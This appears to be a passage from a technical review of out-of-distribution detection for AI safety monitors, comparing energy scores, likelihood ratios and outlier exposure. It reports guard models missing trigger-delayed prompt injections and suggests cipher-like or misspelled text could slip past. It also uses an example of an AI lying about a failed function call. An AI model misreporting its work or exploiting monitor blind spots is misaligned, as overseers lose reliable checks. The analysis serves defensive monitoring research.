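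| Method | FPR@95, CIFAR-10 | FPR@95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy without fine-tuning | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.3% | 47.6% |

These were strong results in 2020, and fine-tuning barely changed the classifiers' accuracy. The researchers took the outliers from a huge collection of small web images after removing the CIFAR images from it.

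Training the CIFAR-100 classifier to give one large set of outliers higher energy helped with some unfamiliar images much more than with others, which the averages don't show. This energy fine-tuning cut FPR@95 from 86% to 29% on house numbers, but only from 81% to 67% on iSUN, a collection of scenes. Mahalanobis distance achieved 26% on iSUN.

### An energy loss in a real monitor

Meta adapted this method for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a monitor that detects prompt injections and jailbreaks. According to its model card, the training loss penalises very negative energy on harmless prompts. This is the reverse of the first term above, which penalises familiar inputs for having too much energy. Meta wanted to stop the monitor from overfitting to the harmless prompts in its training data. The monitor only labels prompts "benign" or "malicious" and doesn't output energy as an OOD score.

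Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% for the previous version to 97.5% for the new one on a private benchmark built from datasets not in the training data. Meta credits the new loss. But the new version also had more training data and a simpler set of labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

The same monitor did worse in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of injections that wait for a trigger. Without further training, it had an AUROC of 0.93 but caught only 14% of the attacks at its default threshold. In Biswas's experiment, this monitor, the larger Prompt-Guard-2, rated most hidden attacks as almost certainly harmless. Training with the energy loss may have improved the monitor, but it still gave confident but wrong scores to new kinds of attack.

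### Doubt between known labels

Li and colleagues object to all logit scores, including MSP and energy, because they think these scores measure label uncertainty rather than OOD uncertainty.

One of their experiments resembles monitoring because the classifier had only two labels. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs as trucks. Its confidence on dogs overlapped completely with its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

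The opposite error occurs when familiar inputs are ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects, so more than one label fits. Classifiers were much less certain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images. Li and colleagues tested whether logit scores could separate them from images of new classes, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. The scores were close to chance at separating one class of unfamiliar images, striped textures, from even ordinary ImageNet images, because the classifiers were often confident about the stripes.

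Across 14 image classifiers and three collections of unfamiliar images, the average FPR@95 was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for each of the other logit scores, including energy. Larger models did better, but even the largest accepted 45% to 56% of the images in the hardest collection as familiar, depending on the score.

Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset for natural language inference. On sentence pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, FPR@95 was 95% to 96% for every logit score, no better than guessing. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, it was 83% to 88%. (The paper's text says above 92% for QNLI, but its table gives these lower figures.)

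The SNLI result is less serious than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI and differs mainly in the type of text. A good classifier should often be confident on SNLI, and a developer might not want the monitor to flag these inputs. QNLI is a stronger example because it has a different task, which is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

The objection applies more to MSP than to energy. Logits of (2, −2) and (12, 8) give the same label probabilities but different energies, so energy can in principle measure something other than uncertainty between labels. Li and colleagues' conclusion still holds for ordinary two-label monitors, because cross-entropy doesn't train the average logit to track familiarity. Energy fine-tuning does, but only for the outliers it uses.

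Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) provide independent support for the objection in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They tested OOD detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training. MSP separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an average AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC fell to 0.68 when the familiar images were misclassified, so MSP was partly detecting mistakes. The GRAM detector, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.90 in both cases.

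### Where energy stands now

The usual defence of logit scores is that they work well enough in practice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple scores such as MSP are still highly competitive on benchmarks. Some newer methods also use energy as a component. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors and found that SCALE, which rescales a network's internal activations and is typically combined with an energy score, did best on average. But no detector was best for every classifier, and SCALE's results varied a lot with how the classifier had been trained.

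Whether plain energy beats MSP also depends on the network. Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, compared them on three ImageNet classifiers, averaging over five collections of unfamiliar images:

| Classifier | FPR@95, MSP | FPR@95, energy |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | 67.1% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.6% | 53.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.3% | 61.6% |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found a similar pattern. MSP was best for one of its three networks, energy for another, and the highest logit alone for the third. For models that match images with text, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the ranking of OOD scores doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. A developer therefore can't assume that the score ranked best in a published comparison will be best for a new monitor.

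All of these methods struggle when the unfamiliar inputs are close to familiar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images that ImageNet's creators had mistakenly assigned to one of its classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. They tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, and the best combination had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. Energy wasn't the best detector for any of the eight classifiers, by either FPR@95 or AUROC.

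For one of these classifiers, the best detector on each of the older, mostly easier collections had an FPR@95 between 1.2% and 48.2%. Most of these best results came from methods that use the network's internal features, alone or with the logits.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) makes a more limited case for OOD scores. It proposes two scores with separate thresholds, for example energy to reject unfamiliar inputs and MSP to reject doubtful labels. On a standard set of image benchmarks, adding an OOD score to MSP helped noticeably with far outliers but only slightly with near ones. The failed function call in the playlist conversation would be a near outlier.

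Energy also has an advantage on these image benchmarks that it would not have in a two-label monitor. A classifier with 1,000 labels has 999 independent differences between its logits, which MSP reduces to one number. Energy can recover some of the lost information even if the average logit is useless. A two-label monitor has only one difference, and MSP already captures its size, so energy can improve on MSP only through the average logit.

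## Do likelihood ratios measure unfamiliarity better?

The energy score estimates familiarity from a classifier, which was only trained to tell labels apart. A generative model instead learns the distribution of the inputs. It gives every input *x* a likelihood *p(x)*, which is a probability for text and a probability density for continuous data such as hidden states. A developer could train a generative model on a monitor's training data and treat inputs with low likelihood as unfamiliar.

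In practice, raw likelihood is a poor measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Likelihood ratios, which compare an input's likelihood under two models or distributions, often do much better. But a ratio detects only the kinds of unfamiliar input that its second distribution represents.

### Why raw likelihood fails

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model for images, on CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. The model averaged 3.464 bits on CIFAR-10 test images but 2.389 on photographs of house numbers, which it was not trained on. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the model gave a typical house-number photograph about 2<sup>3,300</sup> times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Images of a single colour had an even higher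 likelihood, at 0.589 bits.

Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. Flagging images with high likelihood instead of low isn't a solution either, because a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and less variance. Lower variance can give outliers a higher density than familiar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs have 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Up to a constant, the log density is minus half the sum of the squared features, which averages −50 for familiar inputs. Outliers with the same mean and half the standard deviation average −12.5, so their density is typically far higher. The density is highest where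 every feature is zero, although a familiar input is almost never near that point.

A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), therefore tests whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value for familiar data. In the example, this test accepts values near −50 and rejects both −12.5 and 0. It worked in several cases where raw likelihood had failed. Li and colleagues object that the choice of which quantity should be typical is arbitrary. For example, the all-zero point is very atypical by its distance from the centre but perfectly typical by the average of its features.

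The length of a text can distort its raw likelihood. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) treated newsgroup posts as familiar and short sentences from film reviews as unfamiliar. The raw likelihood from Llama 2, an open language model, had an AUROC of 0.008, which means it nearly always ranked a film-review sentence as more familiar than a newsgroup post. The newsgroup posts were much longer, and each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes this direct effect, and Feng and colleagues use perplexity, a per-token measure of this kind, as an OOD score for monitors.

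### Density depends on the coordinates

These failures might suggest that the models were just not good enough. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem would remain with a perfect model and unlimited data. If an invertible function *f* re-expresses an input *x*, the density changes as follows:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

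The last factor measures how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. If a measurement between 0 and 1 has density 2*x*, the density is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1, so 0.1 looks more like an outlier. If we record the square of the measurement instead, we divide the density by the derivative of *x*², which is 2*x*, so the new density is 2*x*/(2*x*) = 1 everywhere. The squares contain the same information, but none of them looks like an outlier.

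Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, a similar change of coordinates can flatten a distribution with any number of dimensions, and another can reverse the order of the densities. A threshold on any density, including one fitted to a monitor's hidden states, therefore depends on an assumption about which coordinates are right. Developers rarely state or defend that assumption.

Text is discrete, so re-encoding it doesn't change its probability. But text has a related problem, which Li and colleagues illustrate with a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns these frequencies gives every dog a lower likelihood than every cat, which makes the dogs look more like outliers. Similarly, an honest report of a failed function call could have a low likelihood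 only because there are many ways to word it.

### Dividing by a background model

A ratio of two densities avoids the coordinate problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. If the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are both known, thresholding their ratio also gives the highest possible recall at any given false-positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But nobody knows the distribution of all unfamiliar inputs, so a developer needs a stand-in for it. Zhang and colleagues point out that using raw likelihood amounts to choosing a uniform stand-in, in which every string of characters is equally likely.

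Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, chose a noisy version of the familiar data. They noticed that a model trained on pictures of clothing gave high likelihoods to images with many black pixels, and handwritten digits have even more black pixels than clothes do. They therefore trained a second, background model on copies of the familiar data in which they had replaced a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%. The noise destroys the shapes but preserves general statistics. Their score is

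$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where *θ* is the ordinary model and *θ*<sub>0</sub> the background model. Suppose an input consists of an independent background part *x<sub>B</sub>* and a meaningful part *x<sub>S</sub>*. Each log-likelihood is then the sum of a term for each part. If both models describe the background equally well, the background terms cancel and only the difference on *x<sub>S</sub>* remains. A low score counts as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

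| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The improvement was much smaller on the bacteria test, which is the most realistic because the outliers were unknown when the cutoff was set. Ren and colleagues also tuned the background model on a separate set of outliers, so the method relied on some assumptions about what would be unfamiliar.

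### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

For text, there is now a more convenient stand-in. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a language model on familiar texts and compare it with the base model it came from:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

The base model represents human language in general. Fine-tuning should raise the likelihood of familiar texts much more than it does for other texts, so a high ratio of base to fine-tuned likelihood suggests that a text is unfamiliar. For example, suppose fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of a long familiar chat from −300 to −200 and lowers the log-likelihood of a short unfamiliar question from −40 to −45. By raw likelihood, the question looks more familiar. The log ratios are −100 for the chat and 5 for the question, so the ratio correctly ranks the question as less familiar.

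The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests an assistant supports | Requests it doesn't support | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Legitimate Enron emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
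| Legitimate text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The likelihood ratio identified unfamiliar texts almost perfectly when they came from a very different source. It was less reliable for unsupported requests, which resemble the supported ones. A method that used the labels of the supported requests scored 0.982 on this task.

The likelihood ratio works less well when the stand-in is wrong, as it was for the spam text messages. Many of them contain misspellings meant to get past filters, and Zhang and colleagues explain that such messages don't look like the natural language that the base model represents. If both models assign a misspelled message a low likelihood, dividing one likelihood by the other removes what made the message stand out. A larger version of Llama 2 did even worse, at 0.810. A monitor could have the same weakness against attacks written in a cipher or with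 strange characters.

Short inputs are another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ratio could detect general-knowledge questions sent to a language model fine-tuned for mathematics. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13. The ratio for the model's answer, given the question, reached 0.75, because the model answered ordinary questions with pointless calculations. But for a legal model on the same questions, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of only 0.13, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.89. A developer would therefore need to know in advance which part of the conversation to score.

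*Trust The Typical* (2026) objects to these ratios in general because running two language models takes a lot of compute and because the base model has to cover every kind of anomaly.

For a safety monitor, the developer would also have to fine-tune a separate language model on the training texts themselves, because a guard model fine-tuned only to output "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't learn how likely those texts are. In the playlist case, this could work well. The base model's web training data includes many error messages, while the fine-tuning data includes only successful function calls, so the error message should raise the ratio. If the developer added hard negatives to the fine-tuning data, the ratio would fall for similar texts, which would now be familiar, but the method wouldn't raise it for other unfamiliar texts.

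### What a classifier learns from chosen outliers

A developer can also estimate a ratio without any generative model, by training a classifier to separate familiar examples from a set of chosen outliers. Suppose the two sets are equally large, with densities *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub>, and let *q* be the classifier's probability that *x* is an outlier. The contribution of *x* to the average cross-entropy loss is proportional to

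$$-\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\log q \;-\; p_{\text{in}}(x)\log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *p*<sub>out</sub>/*q* = *p*<sub>in</sub>/(1 − *q*), and therefore

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The ideal classifier's log-odds are the log ratio of the two densities. (If the sets differ in size, the log-odds shift by a constant.)

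Now let the familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and let the chosen outliers follow N(2,1). The log ratio is

$$-\frac{(x-2)^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2} = 2x - 2$$

| *x* | Log-odds of being an outlier | Probability of being an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −12 | 0.000006 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.9997 |

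The points −5 and 5 are equally far from the training mean, and familiar data fall that far away less than once in a million draws. The classifier correctly flags 5 as unfamiliar, but it gives odds of about 163,000 to 1 that −5 is familiar, which are higher than the odds it gives for an ordinary point at 0.

The classifier's answer is correct if every input has to come from one of the two distributions, since −5 would then almost certainly come from the familiar one. But a real input can come from somewhere else, and the training never covers that possibility. More data from the same two distributions would only make the classifier more accurate at telling those two apart.

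Spreading the outliers more widely helps. If they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the log-odds become 0.48*x*² − 1.61, and the classifier flags −5 and 5 equally, with log-odds of 10.4. However, it becomes less certain near the familiar data, and the probability at 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.58. A single number can be unusual only by being too high or too low, but texts can be unusual in so many ways that any set of outliers a developer can collect will leave most of them out. This limit applies to borderline outliers too, although real networks may generalise from them better or worse than the ideal classifier.

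Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third class for outliers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as outliers, presumably because they resemble cups. It often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

The method of estimating the ratio also matters. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to tell pictures of clothing from noisy copies. In theory, its log-odds estimate the same quantity as their background ratio. Yet its AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 0.455, slightly worse than guessing, while the ratio of two generative models scored 0.994. They suggest that the classifier learned features that help detect noise but don't carry over to other outliers. It was trained only on clothes and noisy clothes, so its training didn't determine how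 it should score digits.

### The same derivation for hard negatives

The derivation also applies to the harm score of an ordinary monitor, with "harmful" and "safe" in place of "outlier" and "familiar". Let *N*<sub>harm</sub>, *N*<sub>safe</sub> and *N*<sub>hard</sub> be the numbers of harmful examples, ordinary safe examples and hard negatives, and let *h(x)* be the density of the hard negatives. The ideal monitor's odds that *x* is harmful are

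$$\frac{N_{\text{harm}}\,p_{\text{harm}}(x)}{N_{\text{safe}}\,p_{\text{safe}}(x) + N_{\text{hard}}\,h(x)}$$

Suppose 50 harmful examples and 10 safe ones use hacking vocabulary in a certain way. The ideal harm score for such a text is 50/60, or 0.83. Adding 200 hard negatives of this kind lowers it to 50/260, or 0.19. Wherever *h(x)* is zero, the odds stay the same.

For the lie about the playlist, all three densities are zero. The odds are therefore zero divided by zero, with or without the hard negatives, so the training data don't determine the score. The same was true for the failed calls in the three-feature monitor.

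### Better density models can be worse detectors

Progress in generative modelling may not make raw likelihood good enough. Li and colleagues show why with the same two normal distributions. They model the familiar data as N(*μ*,1) and use low likelihood as the sign of an outlier. The most accurate model has *μ* = 0 and an AUROC of about 0.86. As *μ* moves towards minus infinity, the AUROC rises towards 0.92, even though the model's fit to the familiar data gets worse without limit.

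This happens because, when *μ* is far to the left, likelihood falls steadily as *x* increases. Ranking points by low likelihood is then the same as ranking them by *x*, and the classifier with log-odds 2*x* − 2 gives the same ranking. The bad model performs better because its error happens to help it detect outliers centred at 2. If the outliers were centred at −2 instead, its AUROC would drop to about 0.08.

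Experiments with real images gave similar results. Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each class's features in an ImageNet classifier, as the Mahalanobis method does. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance, which describes how the features vary together, with a trivial one. The fit to familiar images got worse, while the detection of images from new classes steadily improved. They also trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of faces. The models that assigned the lowest likelihoods to faces were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond a certain point, detection got worse as the likelihoods of faces increased.

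A much more powerful generative model can also fail. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet was reasonably good at detecting photographs of plants and animals from another collection, but failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could often restore noisy texture images accurately, even though it had never trained on the collection they came from. Generalising well helps a model generate images, but it also makes new inputs harder to distinguish from familiar ones.

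### A ratio between "safe" and "unsafe"

LLaDA-Guard, the well-calibrated guard model from *Safety Reconstructed*, uses a likelihood ratio to judge harm. Instead of predicting a label from the text, it takes each label in turn and measures how well that label explains the text:

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

If both labels are equally common, the harm score is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). When LLaDA-Guard judges an AI's response, both likelihoods also depend on the user's prompt, which stays visible.

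The underlying model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To estimate a likelihood, LLaDA-Guard gives the model one of the labels, hides a random 15% of the tokens in the text, and adds up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens. It then scales the sum up to the whole text. For a 200-token response, it hides 30 tokens and multiplies the sum by 200/30. For each label, it averages the results over three random selections of tokens.

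The table gives expected calibration errors for four of the guard models compared. The average covers seven datasets. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

| Guard model | Average | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation data | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
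| WildGuard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 20.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 12.0% | 26.9% | 23.5% |

Llama Guard 3 is close behind LLaDA-Guard on average and is better calibrated on two of the three datasets shown. LLaDA-Guard's advantage is mainly in classification. On the six datasets that contain both safe and unsafe texts, its average F1 is 84.9%, compared with 78.1% for Llama Guard 3.

The ratio itself seems to help with ranking. When the researchers used the same trained model to predict the label directly, the average area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.916 with the ratio to 0.889. This test slightly favours the ratio because the model had been trained for reconstruction. It also doesn't show whether the ratio improved calibration.

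None of this makes *s* an OOD score. Suppose LLaDA-Guard scores two texts of the same length, with these made-up likelihoods:

| Text | Log-likelihood given "unsafe" | Log-likelihood given "safe" | *s* | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −104 | −100 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar | −904 | −900 | −4 | 0.02 |

The second text is very unlikely under both labels, but slightly less unlikely under "safe", and its harm score is the same as the first text's. Anything that makes a text equally unlikely under both labels cancels out in the ratio. In the playlist conversation, the error message would be unlikely under either label, so the verdict could depend on the cheerful wording around it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies here too, but the two distributions are of safe and unsafe texts, not familiar and unfamiliar ones.

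The two-label energy score had a similar problem, since the difference between the logits measured harm and only their average could measure anything else. LLaDA-Guard has an advantage over an ordinary classifier because its training gives the absolute likelihoods some meaning. *Safety Reconstructed* notes that a loss based on *s* alone would allow both likelihoods to be low as long as their order was right, so the researchers added a second loss that rewards a high likelihood under the correct label.

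A developer could use those likelihoods to build an OOD score, for example by averaging *p*(*x* | unsafe) and *p*(*x* | safe). This average alone would be a raw likelihood, with the problems described above. Dividing the likelihood of the text under the original LLaDA-8B-Instruct by this average would give a ratio much like the one Zhang and colleagues tested. *Safety Reconstructed* evaluates the likelihoods only as a measure of harm, so we don't know whether such a score would detect unfamiliar inputs. It would also add computation to a monitor that already needs six passes through the model for each text, where an ordinary guard model typically needs one.

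## Does training on borderline outliers teach a detector to recognise other outliers?

Training on outliers usually helps a detector recognise outliers from other sources, but how much depends heavily on which outliers it was trained on. In image experiments, training on a large and varied set of photographs works well for detecting other kinds of photograph. Choosing outliers that resemble the familiar data often improves results further, although it can make a detector slightly worse at recognising obviously strange inputs. There is much less evidence for text.

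### The outlier-exposure loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the cross-entropy loss of a classifier with *K* labels:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\log f_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x)\Bigr]$$

Here *f<sub>k</sub>(x)* is the probability of label *k*, and *λ* is the weight given to the outliers (0.5 for images and 1 for text). The second term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the labels. In a monitor with two labels, the loss is 1.97 for an outlier with a harm score of 0.02 and falls to its minimum of 0.69 at a score of 0.5. After training, low confidence counts as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

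For an outlier, the gradient for a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to (*p* − 0.5)*x<sub>i</sub>*, so the outlier acts like an example labelled halfway between "safe" and "harmful". In the three-feature monitor, the hard negatives could not change the weight on failed function calls. Suppose a developer then adds an outlier with ten failed calls to the training data. If the other weights and the constant stay the same, training raises that weight to 0.4, where the outlier scores 0.5.

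But the monitor hasn't learned to be uncertain about failed calls in general. It now scores five failed calls at 0.12 and confidently labels twenty as harmful, at 0.98. A deep network can learn to keep the score near 0.5 over a wider range, but the loss rewards this only where there are training outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained their smaller image classifiers with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of web pictures, and tested them with outliers from other collections. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the test outliers and measured the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. Training with outliers, called outlier exposure, cut this share from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. The method also helped when the test outliers looked nothing like the training ones. For a classifier of house numbers trained with web pictures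 as outliers, the share fell from 11.4% to 0.3% when the test outliers were emojis.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Using only 50,000 of the web pictures gave almost the same results as using all of them. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and adding more barely helped. When the outliers were noisy copies of the familiar images, the classifier memorised the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers.

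Hendrycks and colleagues also used outliers to improve a generative model that had assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They penalised the model whenever an outlier's likelihood was not well below a familiar image's. The AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758. For CIFAR-100 images, which look more like CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.524 to 0.685.

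### Choosing the difficult outliers

Most outliers in a large random sample soon become too easy to be useful. If a detector already gives an outlier a 0.999 probability of being one, the error that drives training is only 0.001. For an outlier with a probability of 0.6, the error is 0.4, which is 400 times as large. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with a two-dimensional example. The familiar points form several normally distributed clusters, and the outliers are spread evenly over the space outside them. Random outliers mostly lie far from the clusters, so the detector can separate them with a loose boundary that other outliers can fall inside. Training on outliers near the clusters forces the boundary to be tighter.

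ATOM trains a classifier with an extra class for outliers. Before each pass through the training data, it draws 400,000 images from the pool and sorts them by their probability of being outliers, lowest first. It skips a fraction *q* of the list and trains on the next 100,000 images. With *q* = 0.125, for example, it skips the 50,000 images that look most familiar. Some of those may show familiar classes, and training on them as outliers would teach the classifier to reject familiar inputs. ATOM also makes small changes to some of the outliers to fool the detector, and trains on the altered versions.

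The best value of *q* depended on the data. The table shows the average FPR@95, the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Share of the sorted list skipped | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| 0.125 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.9% | 5.4% | 38.6% |

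Training on the most difficult outliers worked best for house numbers, because hardly any web pictures could be mistaken for them. For CIFAR-100, it gave the worst results, probably because the pool contained many pictures similar to those in its 100 classes. Chen and colleagues chose *q* on separate validation data and used 0.5 for CIFAR-100, although 0.125 did better on the test outliers.

### What the ATOM theorem assumes

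Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified problem in which familiar inputs follow a single normal distribution in *d* dimensions, with the same spread in every direction. The detector accepts everything inside a ball and rejects everything else. A small share ν of the outlier pool lies on a sphere just outside the familiar data, an equal share consists of familiar inputs included by mistake, and the rest are far away. The method first estimates the ball from familiar data, then adjusts the ball's position using only the pool examples at a moderate distance from its centre.

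With enough data, the resulting detector rejects almost all test outliers from any distribution that lies almost entirely outside a slightly larger ball, even if those outliers don't resemble the training ones. This seems to contradict the density-ratio example, in which a classifier trained on outliers on one side of the familiar data confidently accepted an outlier on the other side.

The difference arises because a detector that accepts only inputs inside a ball rejects strange inputs in every direction, including those where it has never seen an outlier. Given enough familiar data, a developer could get a good detector in this simplified problem without any outliers. Outliers only reduce the number of familiar examples needed, from roughly *d*/γ² to *d*/γ⁴, where *d* is the number of dimensions and γ measures the gap between familiar inputs and outliers. With 10,000 dimensions and a γ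 of about 3.2, that is about 100 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, a neural network need not learn a closed boundary like this.

The theorem also assumes that the useful outliers surround the familiar data. Their density everywhere on the sphere must be at least η times that of an even spread, and the required pool size grows with 1/(ν²η²). If outliers are ten times rarer in the thinnest region, the guarantee needs a pool 100 times as large. If one region has none, η is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

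### Selection as a sequence of choices

ATOM selects outliers using the detector's current scores, so an outlier that the detector wrongly rates as easy may never be selected for training. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) addresses this by treating selection as a series of choices under uncertainty.

POEM gives each outlier a boundary score, which is minus the absolute value of its logit for being an outlier. An outlier with a logit of 0.2 has a boundary score of −0.2 and an estimated probability of 0.55 of being an outlier, so it is close to the boundary. One with a logit of 4 has a boundary score of −4 and a probability of 0.98. The logit is a weighted sum of the network's features, and POEM keeps a probability distribution over possible weights rather than a single best set.

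In each training round, it draws one set of weights from this distribution and uses them to score 400,000 outliers. It trains on the 50,000 with the highest boundary scores, using the energy loss described earlier, and then updates the distribution. If the data leave a weight uncertain, different draws can give the same outlier very different scores, so an outlier that looks easy in one round may look difficult in the next and be selected. This method is called Thompson sampling.

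The theorem in *POEM* is narrower than ATOM's. It assumes that familiar inputs and outliers follow two normal distributions, centred at μ and −μ, with a flat boundary between them. The proven limit on the detector's errors is lower if the selected outliers lie close to the boundary. But this limit applies to errors on outliers from the same distribution as the training ones, so the theorem gives no guarantee for other outliers.

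### Benchmark results in 2020 and 2022

Both papers tested on the same six collections of unfamiliar images, and the table shows the average FPR@95. "Mined" means the method used its current scores to select difficult outliers, as ATOM does.

| Outlier pool and method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Web pictures (ATOM paper)** | | |
| No outliers, MSP | 50.5% | 78.1% |
| Random outliers, outlier exposure | 3.7% | 49.2% |
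| Mined outliers | 1.9% | 36.9% |
| Mined and altered outliers (ATOM) | 1.7% | 32.3% |
| **ImageNet pictures (POEM paper)** | | |
| No outliers, MSP | 59.0% | 80.3% |
| Random outliers, outlier exposure | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| Random outliers, energy loss | 4.6% | 19.3% |
| Mined outliers | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| POEM | 2.5% | 15.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training on any outliers at all. On CIFAR-100, POEM improved on random selection by about four percentage points but doubled the training time. Tripling the number of random outliers made almost no difference. Choosing outliers by their current scores did no better than random selection on CIFAR-100 when the pool came from ImageNet.

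The pool made a bigger difference than the selection method. Ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 had an FPR@95 of 49.2% with web pictures and 19.5% with ImageNet pictures, although other details of the training may have differed. When Chen and colleagues changed only the pool in one of their tests, ATOM's rate fell from 32.3% to 15.5%.

Four of the six test collections contain photographs of scenes, and the other two contain house numbers and textures. They are separate from the training outliers but still mostly ordinary photographs, so we can learn little from these results about radically different inputs. When Chen and colleagues made small adversarial changes to the test outliers, a detector trained with outlier exposure accepted 99.9% of them on CIFAR-10, while ATOM, which had trained on similar changes, accepted 20.6%.

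### Outliers made from familiar images

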